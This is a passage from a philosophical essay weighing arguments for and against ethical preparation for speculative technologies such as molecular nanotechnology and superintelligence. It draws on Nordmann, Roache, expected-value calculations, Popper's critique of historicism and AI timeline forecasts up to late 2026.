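Nordmann finds the same pattern in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's view that, if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, people need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise their economies. He suggests that such reasoning persuades people because they confuse what is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it, with what engineers can build. Drexler's exploratory engineering, which deals only with physical possibility, invites this confusion.

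People also shift the burden of proof. Anyone who wants action on global warming has to produce evidence of warming, but Nordmann complains that Nick Bostrom reversed this burden for AI. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that anyone picturing 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption. Nordmann took this to mean that we must take anything seriously unless we can be sure it is impossible. He was right to reject that principle, because people can almost never be sure that something is impossible, but Bostrom had not clearly endorsed it. Bostrom concluded only that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years, which looks like sensible advice twenty years later.

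Nordmann thinks the debate about global warming went better. In his account, people who heard that "if current trends continue, the sea will cover the Netherlands within a few decades" asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, rather than working out an ethics for life under water. Evidence can answer those questions. He wanted similar checks on nanotechnology. *Against nanoethics*, a blog report of a meeting near Edinburgh at which he spoke, lists his recommendations. They include an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility, and a review by historians and statisticians of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's thesis about exponential growth. Unlike Carrico, Nordmann wanted experts to examine feasibility before ethicists based arguments on it.

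Nordmann also makes an argument that does not depend on the strength of the evidence. Ethicists who ask whether an imagined future would be good need a standard to judge it by. If they appeal to a fixed human nature, they make a dubious metaphysical claim. If they use present values, they rely on a standard that the imagined change is supposed to make obsolete. They could tell future people what is good for them, which is paternalistic, or decline to judge. Nordmann would rather they asked why anyone should now accept a particular promise about technology, because they can answer that question with the values they already have.

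Nordmann's argument about standards is fairly persuasive about human enhancement, where nobody knows what the altered people would care about. It is much weaker against preparing for disasters, because nobody needs to imagine the outlook of a transformed species to see that it would be bad if a machine killed everyone. Someone preparing for extinction can therefore accept everything Nordmann says about standards and keep preparing.

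### Whether ethical attention is scarce

Even a careful debate about a remote technology takes up people's time. Nordmann calls ethical concern "a scarce resource" and says nobody should squander it on incredible futures. He points out that while ethicists worried about machines that would read thoughts from the brain, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation to affect it. The technique helps patients with tremors or severe depression, but it also influences mood, and Nordmann describes it as performing very small lobotomies.

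Nordmann developed the point with Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy. In 2003, three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that the science of nanotechnology was advancing quickly and the ethics was falling behind. Nordmann and Rip (2009) reported in *Mind the gap revisited* that six years later nanoethics had its own journal, at least ten books, and more than a hundred papers and reports. They argued that ethicists had now moved ahead of the science, meeting a growing demand for nanoethics with "an over-supply of speculative ethics".

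In a book on nanoethics, the editors had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the opportunity cost, the value of what else the same people could have done. For example, ethicists discussed what would happen when new tests revealed diseases that nobody could treat, though it was doubtful that the extra data would diagnose anything. They paid little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it, and such debate makes the technology they imagine look more credible.

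The count of books and papers shows that the field grew quickly, but not what the ethicists would otherwise have written about. If they were responding to a market, as Nordmann and Rip suggest, some of this attention would probably not have existed without the grand promises. A philosopher who stopped writing about mind-reading might easily turn to free will instead of remote monitoring.

*Speculative Ethics*, by the University of Otago bioethicists King, Whitaker and Jones, offers better evidence that one issue can crowd out others. It describes how ethicists who wrote about stem cells were so preoccupied with the moral status of embryos that they neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. The moral status of embryos was also a present issue, though, because researchers were destroying embryos at the time. Scarce attention is a reason to choose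 topics carefully, but it does not by itself favour present issues over future ones.

King and colleagues also describe speculation that proved useful. The Human Genome Project set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 Francis Collins, who directed the US genome institute, imagined that by 2010 doctors would be prescribing preventive drugs based on a patient's genes, which was far too optimistic. The early work on ethics still helped people write suitable guidelines and laws, plausibly because employers and insurers could misuse genetic information long before doctors could do much with it. It also helped that the project was actually sequencing the genome, which gave the ethicists something concrete to study.

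### Rebecca Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and thought people should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, whether or not it lies in the present. King and colleagues sum up her main argument roughly like this:

1. Some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very beneficial.
2. People ought to work out which are which, so that they can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the beneficial ones, and this takes ethical judgment.
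3. Therefore, people ought to give ethical consideration to future possibilities.

Few would deny that some possibilities would be very harmful or beneficial. Roache argues that ethical judgment is needed because if ethicists wait for problems to arrive, they can only clean up afterwards, while scientists develop their technologies without moral guidance. Her example is carbon capture, which exists because people judged global warming to be bad and then imagined a way of dealing with it. King and colleagues answer that this project began from a present problem and that only the solution was speculative. They are right, and Nordmann could accept speculation of that kind.

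They object more strongly to the conclusion. To find out which possibilities deserve attention, they say, ethicists would have to imagine and evaluate all of them, and there are infinitely many. This requirement seems too strict. An emergency nurse sorts patients after only a quick look at each, and people can sort possibilities in much the same way. But the objection shows that Roache's argument, as it stands, gives nobody a reason to prepare for superintelligence in particular.

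Roache's most important point is that unlikely outcomes can still deserve preparation. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis considers how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is, so a severe enough outcome can justify preparing even if it will almost certainly not happen. She gives the example of a child trapped in a cave. Most people would be horrified if a rescue team stayed at home because it would probably not find the child alive. She also mentions a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the plaintiffs feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

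King and colleagues reply that the lawsuit shows only what the plaintiffs believed. If any chance of catastrophe were enough to forbid an activity, chemists could never make a new compound, because it might conceivably destroy the ozone layer. In response to the cave example, they imagine several children lost in different caves, with too few rescuers to search them all at once, and argue that the rescuers should start where they are most likely to succeed. That is correct if each cave holds one child, but if the least promising cave held a thousand, the rescuers might well go there first. People who worry about extinction think they are in that situation.

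Roache's example of antibiotics supports her critics' case. She argued that a strict focus on the present would neglect the future problem of bacteria resistant to every antibiotic. King and colleagues point out that resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* was already killing patients, so anyone who developed an alternative to antibiotics would be solving both the present problem and the future one. Carrico's advice fits cases like this best. But not every danger has a present version, and King and colleagues concede that people who attend only to current and imminent problems may fail to prepare for some serious harms. They favor working on present problems unless a future harm is large enough to override that preference. Roache admits that some projects are too speculative to be worth the resources. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give each consideration.

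### Exploring without prescribing

Armin Grunwald, in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, takes a position between the two sides of this dispute. He asks which assumptions about the future an ethical judgment depends on, and how good the evidence for them is. If an ethicist wants to tell people what to do, the assumptions have to be fairly reliable, and for remote technologies they aren't. But philosophers can still use speculation to explore what an idea means, for example by asking whether someone who lived for a thousand years would remain the same person, or what would count as improving a human being. The answers might be useful later if the technology comes closer, but a parliament can't use them to decide what to fund or ban this year.

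Nordmann can accept nearly all of this. He has no objection to philosophers who use an improbable scenario as Descartes used his evil demon, to learn something from it without believing it. *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines* (Michelfelder, 2011) argues that speculation can bring out values, reframe issues and raise questions that people might otherwise miss. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (Johnson and Romanis, 2023) warns that holding all bioethics to the same standards of practical impact may restrict speculative work too much.

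The compromise gives the preparing groups much less than they wanted. The Foresight Institute studied self-copying machines to set rules for designers to follow, not to clarify the concept of reproduction. Justifying such rules requires an argument that people should act, and the best one available uses probabilities.

### The argument from expected value

Defenders of speculation often rely on what *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* calls "mere possibility arguments", which rest on the claim that nobody can rule a technology out. A better defence is to keep Nordmann's "if" and estimate how likely it is. In the comments on *Still More on Superlativity*, Nick Tarleton argued that if superintelligence had a nontrivial chance of arriving within a few decades, and would transform the world if it did, people should put far more effort into thinking about it than the "nearly zero"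 they were then spending. Another commenter, Utilitarian, compared this to developing drugs. If 90 per cent of new HIV drugs fail in trials, a company should pay at most a tenth of what it would pay for a guaranteed success, but would be foolish to pay nothing.

Both were reasoning about expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Some invented figures show how the argument works. Suppose an imagined technology could kill all 8 billion people alive. There is a 0.1 chance that it is feasible at all. If it is, there is a 0.3 chance that someone builds it within the relevant period, and if someone does, there is a 0.2 chance that it takes the form that the preparers imagined. If all of that happens, there is a 0.05 chance that their preparation averts a disaster that would otherwise have killed everyone. The chance that preparation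 saves the world is then

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0003

and 0.0003 of 8 billion is 2.4 million expected lives. Nobody has dropped the "if" here. There are four of them, each with a heavy discount, and preparation still looks like an excellent use of a few people's time.

But the calculation assumes that preparation can only help. Suppose that, if the technology arrives in the imagined form, there is also a 0.04 chance that preparation causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. The last factor falls from 0.05 to 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, and the benefit falls to 480,000 expected lives. If the chance of causing a disaster is 0.05, the benefit is zero. The table shows the effect of changing the assumptions, except for the chances of 0.3 for the period and 0.2 for the form, which stay the same. All its figures are again invented.

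| Chance that the technology is feasible | Chance that preparation averts a disaster | Chance that preparation causes one | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 2,400,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 240,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 480,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −480,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −4,800,000 |

If a sceptic assumes the technology is ten times less likely, preparation still saves 240,000 lives in expectation. A lower probability shrinks the benefit but can't turn it into a loss. But raising the chance that preparation causes a disaster from 0.04 to 0.06 turns an expected gain of 480,000 lives into an equally large loss. If preparation does more harm than good, better evidence that the technology is coming makes matters worse, because the harm becomes more likely too. Critics who insist that superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology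 is improbable are therefore attacking the strongest part of the argument, and would do better to ask whether abstract preparation helps at all.

Preparation can backfire in ordinary ways. Publicity can speed up the technology or attract people who want it for bad reasons, and rules written for the wrong design can create false confidence. Einstein's precautionary letter to Roosevelt helped to start the programme that built the first atomic bomb. In the discussion of *Still More on Superlativity*, Utilitarian conceded that people should not publicly discuss nuclear weapons or AI if doing so could be expected to speed up development more than it led to useful precautions.

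Utilitarian also explained how abstract work might help. Working out what motives an AI ought to have is partly a philosophical problem that could take a long time, and people can start on it before any such AI exists. They could then give the results to whichever company or army eventually built one. This is plausible, but it depends on the builders reading the results and on the results fitting the machine. People who work from a projection can't test whether they have made a machine safer, as engineers who change an existing one can, so they have little basis for saying that their chance of helping is 0.05 and their chance of doing harm only 0.01. If they really know nothing about either figure, their best estimate of the difference may be close to zero, and then the number of lives at stake doesn't matter.

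That would be too pessimistic about most preparation, since people who think carefully about a danger are presumably more likely to reduce it than to increase it. But that presumption is a much weaker basis for action than the calculation makes it seem, and the weakness is easy to miss when the result is in millions of lives.

The other factors are uncertain as well. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen multiplied a chain of probabilities, giving each a range that he thought a reasonable person might choose. The results ran from 0.2 per cent to just over 70 per cent, and even his more moderate ranges gave anything from about 1 to 50 per cent. Even the lowest estimate, one in 500, is a good reason not to dismiss the Singularity out of hand, but a range this wide is much less helpful for deciding how much to spend.

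Preparation also has to be better than the alternatives. Utilitarian thought that one person's career income, spent on cheap treatments for African children, could prevent more than 50,000 deaths. That looks high, because it would take $50 million at $1,000 a life, a price mentioned in the same discussion. At that price, a donor who gives away $3 million over a lifetime would save 3,000 children. If producing the 2.4 million expected lives in the example takes a thousand careers, each career accounts for 2,400. The two choices are then roughly equal, and even a 0.01 chance that preparation causes a disaster would put the donor clearly ahead.

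Advocates of preparation usually answer that this counts only people alive now and leaves out the future generations Bostrom had in mind. Including them makes the comparison work again but creates a new difficulty.

### Tiny chances and Russell's advice

If 10²⁹ lives are at stake, as in Bostrom's calculation about colonising the galaxies, then a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving them is worth a billion expected lives, more than any ordinary good cause can offer. Philosophers call it fanaticism to follow the arithmetic this far, and fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid.

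A person who is certain to receive a benefit might be offered an exchange for one that is very slightly less likely but a billion times as large. The exchange seems worth making, and so does each further exchange on similar terms. After enough of them, the person has given up a certain benefit for a minute chance of something astronomically good. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that there are only three ways to respond, none of them comfortable. People can accept the result, which is known as fanaticism, or refuse one of the exchanges even though it offers vastly more for a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism, arguing that rejecting it has worse consequences.

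Preparation doesn't always depend on resolving this. A chance of 0.0003 is about one in 3,300, and people sensibly buy insurance against risks that small, so an advocate who can defend such a figure doesn't need fanaticism. An advocate who can claim only a 10⁻²⁰ chance does need it, and also has a worse problem, because at that level nobody can tell whether an action is more likely to help or to harm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this point in *Better safe than sorry* to mock fears about the Large Hadron Collider. He demanded that physicists start the machine as soon as possible, since nobody could rule out that aliens would visit next year and think less of humanity for not having produced a Higgs boson.

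Some people would prefer a rule that ignores small chances. In the comments on *Superlative Summary* (2007), one of Carrico's readers quoted a 1959 interview in which Bertrand Russell advised acting only on what one thinks is probably true, and holding back if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. Russell's example was burning heretics, which he said would have been good if the persecutors' theology had been completely true, but was bad if there was the slightest chance it was false. The reader thought talk of existential risk invited the same fanaticism, because it relied on extremely dubious projections.

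Utilitarian asked what "extremely" meant as a number. The reader said that a number would give only a false sense of precision, but then put the chance that a lone enthusiast might accidentally create an AI over the Christmas holidays at "a fat zero". Utilitarian agreed about the enthusiast, but replied that Russell's rule would exclude most political action, since one person's chance of changing a policy is almost always closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. The same is true of a contribution to research on malaria or cancer.

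This reply confuses the probability that a belief is true with the probability that an action succeeds. A voter can be nearly certain that one candidate is better while knowing that a single vote will almost certainly not decide the election, and Russell's rule, read literally, allows the voter to vote. But people who prepare for superintelligence can use the same distinction. They can believe that AI probably carries a small but real risk of catastrophe and act on that belief, so on this reading the rule excludes very little.

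Russell's warning about disastrous mistakes is more useful. Burning a heretic does certain and irreversible harm for a doubtful benefit. Writing papers about machine ethics in case they are needed does not, and if the machines are never built, the loss is some salaries and a few careers. A group that wanted to ban a field of research, take over a large part of a health budget, or build a dangerous machine before its rivals could would be much closer to Russell's case, and would need far better grounds than a possibility and a very large estimate of what is at stake.

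## Whether the course of technology can be known in advance

An expected-value calculation requires probabilities for whether a technology will arrive, when, and in what form. If Carrico is right that projections are not knowledge, nobody can supply them. Fifty years before Carrico, the philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument about the future of human societies.

### Popper's argument

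Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages. Marxism was his best-known target. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines the proof that Popper gave in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
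2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought his earlier arguments had shown only that historicism was a fruitless method. He regarded this one as a refutation on strictly logical grounds.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper's reason for it was that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. For example, to predict in 1890 exactly what Einstein would discover, someone would have had to state the theory of relativity, and so would have discovered it first. Popper held that a whole society cannot predict its own future results either.

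Popper explained why historians cannot predict the future the way astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. Scientific predictions normally take the form "if X happens, Y will happen". To drop the "if", scientists must know that X holds and will continue to hold, which requires a system that is isolated, stationary and repetitive. The solar system nearly meets these conditions, but AI development is far from meeting them because it depends on chip factories, investors, governments and new ideas, all of which keep changing.

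Popper also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which describe one stretch of history and can reverse when the conditions behind them change. He accepted that trends exist and are useful to watch, which makes him more moderate than Carrico.

If Popper is right, nobody can deduce a timetable for superintelligence from the laws of history, and anyone who calls it inevitable by a certain year is prophesying. But people can still know a good deal about the future. In the first step of his proof, Popper claims only that knowledge influences history. The second step concerns the content of discoveries, and a forecaster can often predict that researchers will reach a result without knowing how they will do it. The proof also doesn't rule out estimating probabilities. A careful futurist can claim to describe tendencies rather than inevitable outcomes, as some of Marx's defenders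 say he did, an objection that Mises Wire mentions and sets aside.

Popper's argument does not support confident scepticism either. If nobody can predict what researchers will learn, nobody can predict that they will fail to learn how to build a superintelligence.

People may also hear a forecast about society and act on it. *No Future for Nanotechnology?* (Nordmann 2008) quotes Armin Grunwald's remark that a perfect forecast would be useless, because nobody could change what it foretold. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy wanted to use people's reactions by describing a catastrophe so credible and repulsive that they would prevent it. Conditional predictions avoid this problem, because "This will happen unless somebody slows it down" can be both true and useful. The most careful AI forecasters now write this way.

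Popper drew a political conclusion close to Carrico's. Because planners cannot know what people will later learn, he wanted governments to tackle acknowledged problems one at a time, so that they could notice unintended effects and correct them.

### What physics can establish

Drexler's exploratory engineering avoids Popper's argument because it doesn't require predicting discoveries. The engineer assumes only known physics and works out a design with generous margins for error. If the design is sound, later engineers should be able to do at least that much, and perhaps more with knowledge that nobody has yet.

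Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, which Drexler took as his model, shows how much this method can establish. Tsiolkovsky related the speed that a rocket gains to the fuel it burns:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, v is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch, m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The ratio m₀/m₁ must therefore be at least e^(7.8/4.4), or about 5.9, so fuel has to make up at least 83 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch. Air resistance and the climb against gravity raise the figure to nearly 90 per cent, which makes the rocket difficult to build but plainly possible.

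Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation in 1903. Nobody could have deduced from it that the first satellite would go up in 1957, that the Soviet Union would launch it, or that the launcher would be a modified nuclear missile. Those facts depended on two world wars and an arms race. Nobody can predict from an equation about exhaust and mass, or from any argument based on physics alone, who will want a rocket, who will pay for it or what else they will use it for.

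No one has derived a design for superintelligence from known physics either. Human brains prove that physical systems can be as intelligent as people, much as living cells proved to Drexler that molecular machines can work. The lower limit on what is possible is therefore roughly the human level, plus whatever engineers could gain by running such a system faster or making many copies.

The same power can also arrive in different forms. I. J. Good pictured a machine that designs a better machine. Drexler argued in 2018 that developers would instead automate their own research task by task, so that AI technology as a whole would improve faster and faster without any single system trying to improve itself. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) notes that by August 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research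 and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. That looks much more like Drexler's version, and someone who had prepared only for Good's might not recognise that the process had started.

### Distance and confidence

People who describe a distant technology often leave out the details yet sound more confident. Robin Hanson thinks human minds generally work this way. *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (Miessler, 2010) reproduces his lists of what goes with "near" and "far" thinking. People thinking about near things notice concrete, messy, incidental details and prefer feasible, safe acts, but they think about distant things in outline, expect trends to continue, and make confident predictions.

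Hanson was drawing on construal level theory, which the psychologists Trope and Liberman set out in *Temporal Construal*. They proposed that the further off an event is, the more people picture it through a few abstract features that seem to capture its essence. *Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (Liberman and Trope, 2006) reported four experiments on how this affects confidence. In one, participants used a theory to predict the results of psychological experiments, and were more confident when they expected the experiments to take place further in the future. In the other three, participants predicted how well they would do on tests. When a test was far off, they ignored whether the questions would be multiple choice or open-ended, and based their predictions on how much they thought they knew about the subject.

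The format of a test can affect the score as much as knowledge of the subject does. A projection such as Drexler's desktop factory leaves out similar practical details, such as how often the machine breaks down, who licenses it and what the raw materials cost. Plans go wrong because of details like these, and leaving them out may be why the projection's author feels confident.

The findings come from exams and psychology experiments, which are very different from molecular manufacturing, so they support Hanson's point without proving it. They are a reason to trust confident forecasts less, but not to believe the opposite forecast. A sceptic who says that human-level AI is centuries away is thinking about something equally remote, with equally few details.

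Richard Jones went further. In remarks quoted on Carrico's blog, Amor Mundi, he said that futurism is about the present, and the "hopes and fears that people have" about where society seems to be heading. He thought this explained why later generations laugh at its flying cars and silvery jump-suits.

This is often an illuminating way to read old futurism, but it can't separate true forecasts from false ones, because sceptical forecasts reflect their time too. Around 2008, Scott Aaronson explained in *The Singularity Is Far* why he did not share Ray Kurzweil's optimism. He saw a few fragile victories in a world that was exhausting its resources and ruining its oceans, while Kurzweil saw steady progress. Aaronson admitted that emotion and experience coloured his own view as much as Kurzweil's. A historian could explain both views as products of the 2000s, but would still have to find out which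 man was right about AI.

Jones also argued more directly that some advances, including human-level AI, need conceptual breakthroughs "whose nature or timing simply cannot be predicted". This is Popper's second step applied to a single technology. The argument now looks doubtful, though it seemed reasonable at the time, because according to Patel the progress of the past decade and a half has not needed much new theory. Much of it followed trends that some people managed to extrapolate.

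### Extrapolating trends in AI

A trend forecaster needs a quantity to measure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR calls this the system's time horizon. In May 2026 it reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of about 3 hours at 80 per cent success.

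Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI could replace a company's programmers once the time horizon reaches one working year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings still to go is

log₂(2,000 / 3) ≈ 9.4

If the horizon doubles every 4 months, this takes about 37 months and ends in mid-2029. If the required horizon is three working years and each doubling takes 5.5 months, 11 doublings remain and the date moves to spring 2031. Both sets of assumptions are realistic. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo switched from the slower assumptions to the faster ones within about three months. His median date for the automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is earlier than these calculations give, partly because his group's model also allows for AI speeding up AI research.

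The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the uncertainty lies in whether the trend will hold, as Popper would have expected. Trends can speed up as well as slow down. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes underestimating AI progress himself. It had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94 per cent.

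Even so, trend forecasters did far better than chance. In 2021 Kokotajlo spent a weekend writing a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) reviewed its predictions in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then act as agents. He also came close on how much computing the largest training run of 2024 would use. He was mostly wrong about society, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided along ideological lines, and AI that changed people's political views.

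*AI 2027*, a more elaborate scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with others in 2025, shows the same pattern. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a year in the scenario takes about eighteen months in reality, which is a good result for such an aggressive forecast. But the scenario also had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and those laboratories still compete with one another.

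Kokotajlo's record is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because he is well known partly for having been right, and among enough forecasters somebody will be right by luck. Luck is a harder way to explain the contrast within his record, since he used the same methods for technology and politics and was right about technology much more often. The contrast suggests that Carrico's premise is too broad as he states it. People can know something useful about what existing systems will be able to do over the next few years, but they know far less about what societies will do with them, which is what Carrico cared about most.

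### What happened to the sceptical forecasts

Aaronson said that if forced "at gunpoint" to guess, he would put human-level AI many centuries or millennia away, though he allowed for surprises. He sensibly pointed out that researchers did not know how to answer much easier questions that came first, and that his own experience of AI had taught him more about making robots pass a ball than about intelligence.

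Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance for knowledge. He argued that anyone who doesn't know how to build an AI will feel that it is very hard, but that this feeling doesn't indicate when it will be built. Flight and atomic energy, he wrote, looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away. He claimed only that nobody could tell when AI would arrive, not that it was near, and on this point he was closer to Popper than Aaronson was.

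Mathematics gives the clearest test of such forecasts. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's AI solved one in September 2026, after 88 hours of work. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called this kind of progress "pure fantasy" when Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025.

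Most of the errors were underestimates of AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have worked quite well. The forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, so people who doubted that society would change quickly have a better record than those who doubted that AI would improve quickly.

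Carrico put the probability of two proposed routes to advanced AI close to zero. Nothing has strictly refuted him, because superintelligence does not exist yet, and even if engineers build it, they may do so by another route. But his readers could reasonably take a figure near zero as advice not to bother about superintelligence, and that advice now looks bad. To use invented figures, suppose it meant a chance of 1 in 1,000 that anyone would build superintelligence by the middle of the century, and that AI was fifty times as likely to solve a Millennium problem by 2026 if superintelligence was on the way as it was otherwise. The solution then raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 50 to 999, or a chance of about 5 per cent, and few people would ignore a 5 per cent chance of something that important.

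Utilitarian had also suggested to Carrico that proving major open problems in mathematics, among other advances, would be a reason to start preparing seriously.

### How far forecasters disagree in 2026

The optimists still do not know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for the date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75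 per cent chance by 2065. Together, these forecasts imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was AI's success in mathematics. Current systems are extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and he thinks AI research consists largely of such problems, because a laboratory can test a new method by checking whether it trains a better model. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that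 AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability.

The *AI 2027* forecasters changed their forecasts even faster. After three months of work inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

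| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
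| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65 per cent before 2028 |

Patel expects his milestone about twenty years sooner than the panel expects its own, although his is in one respect harder, since it is set by the best expert in a field rather than someone at the 90th percentile. Differences in definition therefore do not explain the gap. Timing explains more of it. The panel answered before the Navier–Stokes result and METR's report, and its forecasts were already becoming outdated. Its experts expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR published the figure of about 3 hours for Mythos three days before the survey closed.

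But some of the disagreement remains even among people who have seen the same evidence. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Both thought the situation serious enough to need a plan, and the difference between 20 and 50 per cent matters little in deciding whether to make one.

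The speed of these revisions is a reason for caution. A group that gives something a 4 per cent chance and sees it happen within three months has learned that its model was wrong, and its next model is probably wrong in some way too. The replacement models also gave different dates for the arrival of the automated researcher, from early 2027 to mid-2028, depending on which quantity Lifland and colleagues extrapolated.

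### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

A person might reasonably give up on forecasts this unstable. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended something close to this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He argued that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come, and that nobody is good at predicting the medium-term or long-term results of such radical changes. He concluded that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely.

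Cowen also thought that arguing about doom misleads people. Destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together, so the longer someone reasons about the future as a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become. He was especially suspicious of nine-part arguments built on new concepts. He still supported AI safety work, and had funded some, but he wanted development to continue because the stable world Americans were used to was ending anyway and AI would at least bring benefits.

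In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Nobody would be reassured by being unable to predict what it would do.

Alexander then looked for a better version of the argument and rejected each one he found. One could argue that this invention probably won't wipe out humanity because no major invention ever has. But one could also argue that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, and history doesn't show which comparison is right. Another approach is to list a hundred possible outcomes and give extinction 1 per cent, but then anyone could lower the estimate just by thinking of more outcomes. Nor does a lack of proof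 make the probability zero. Alexander recalled doctors who assured the public early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

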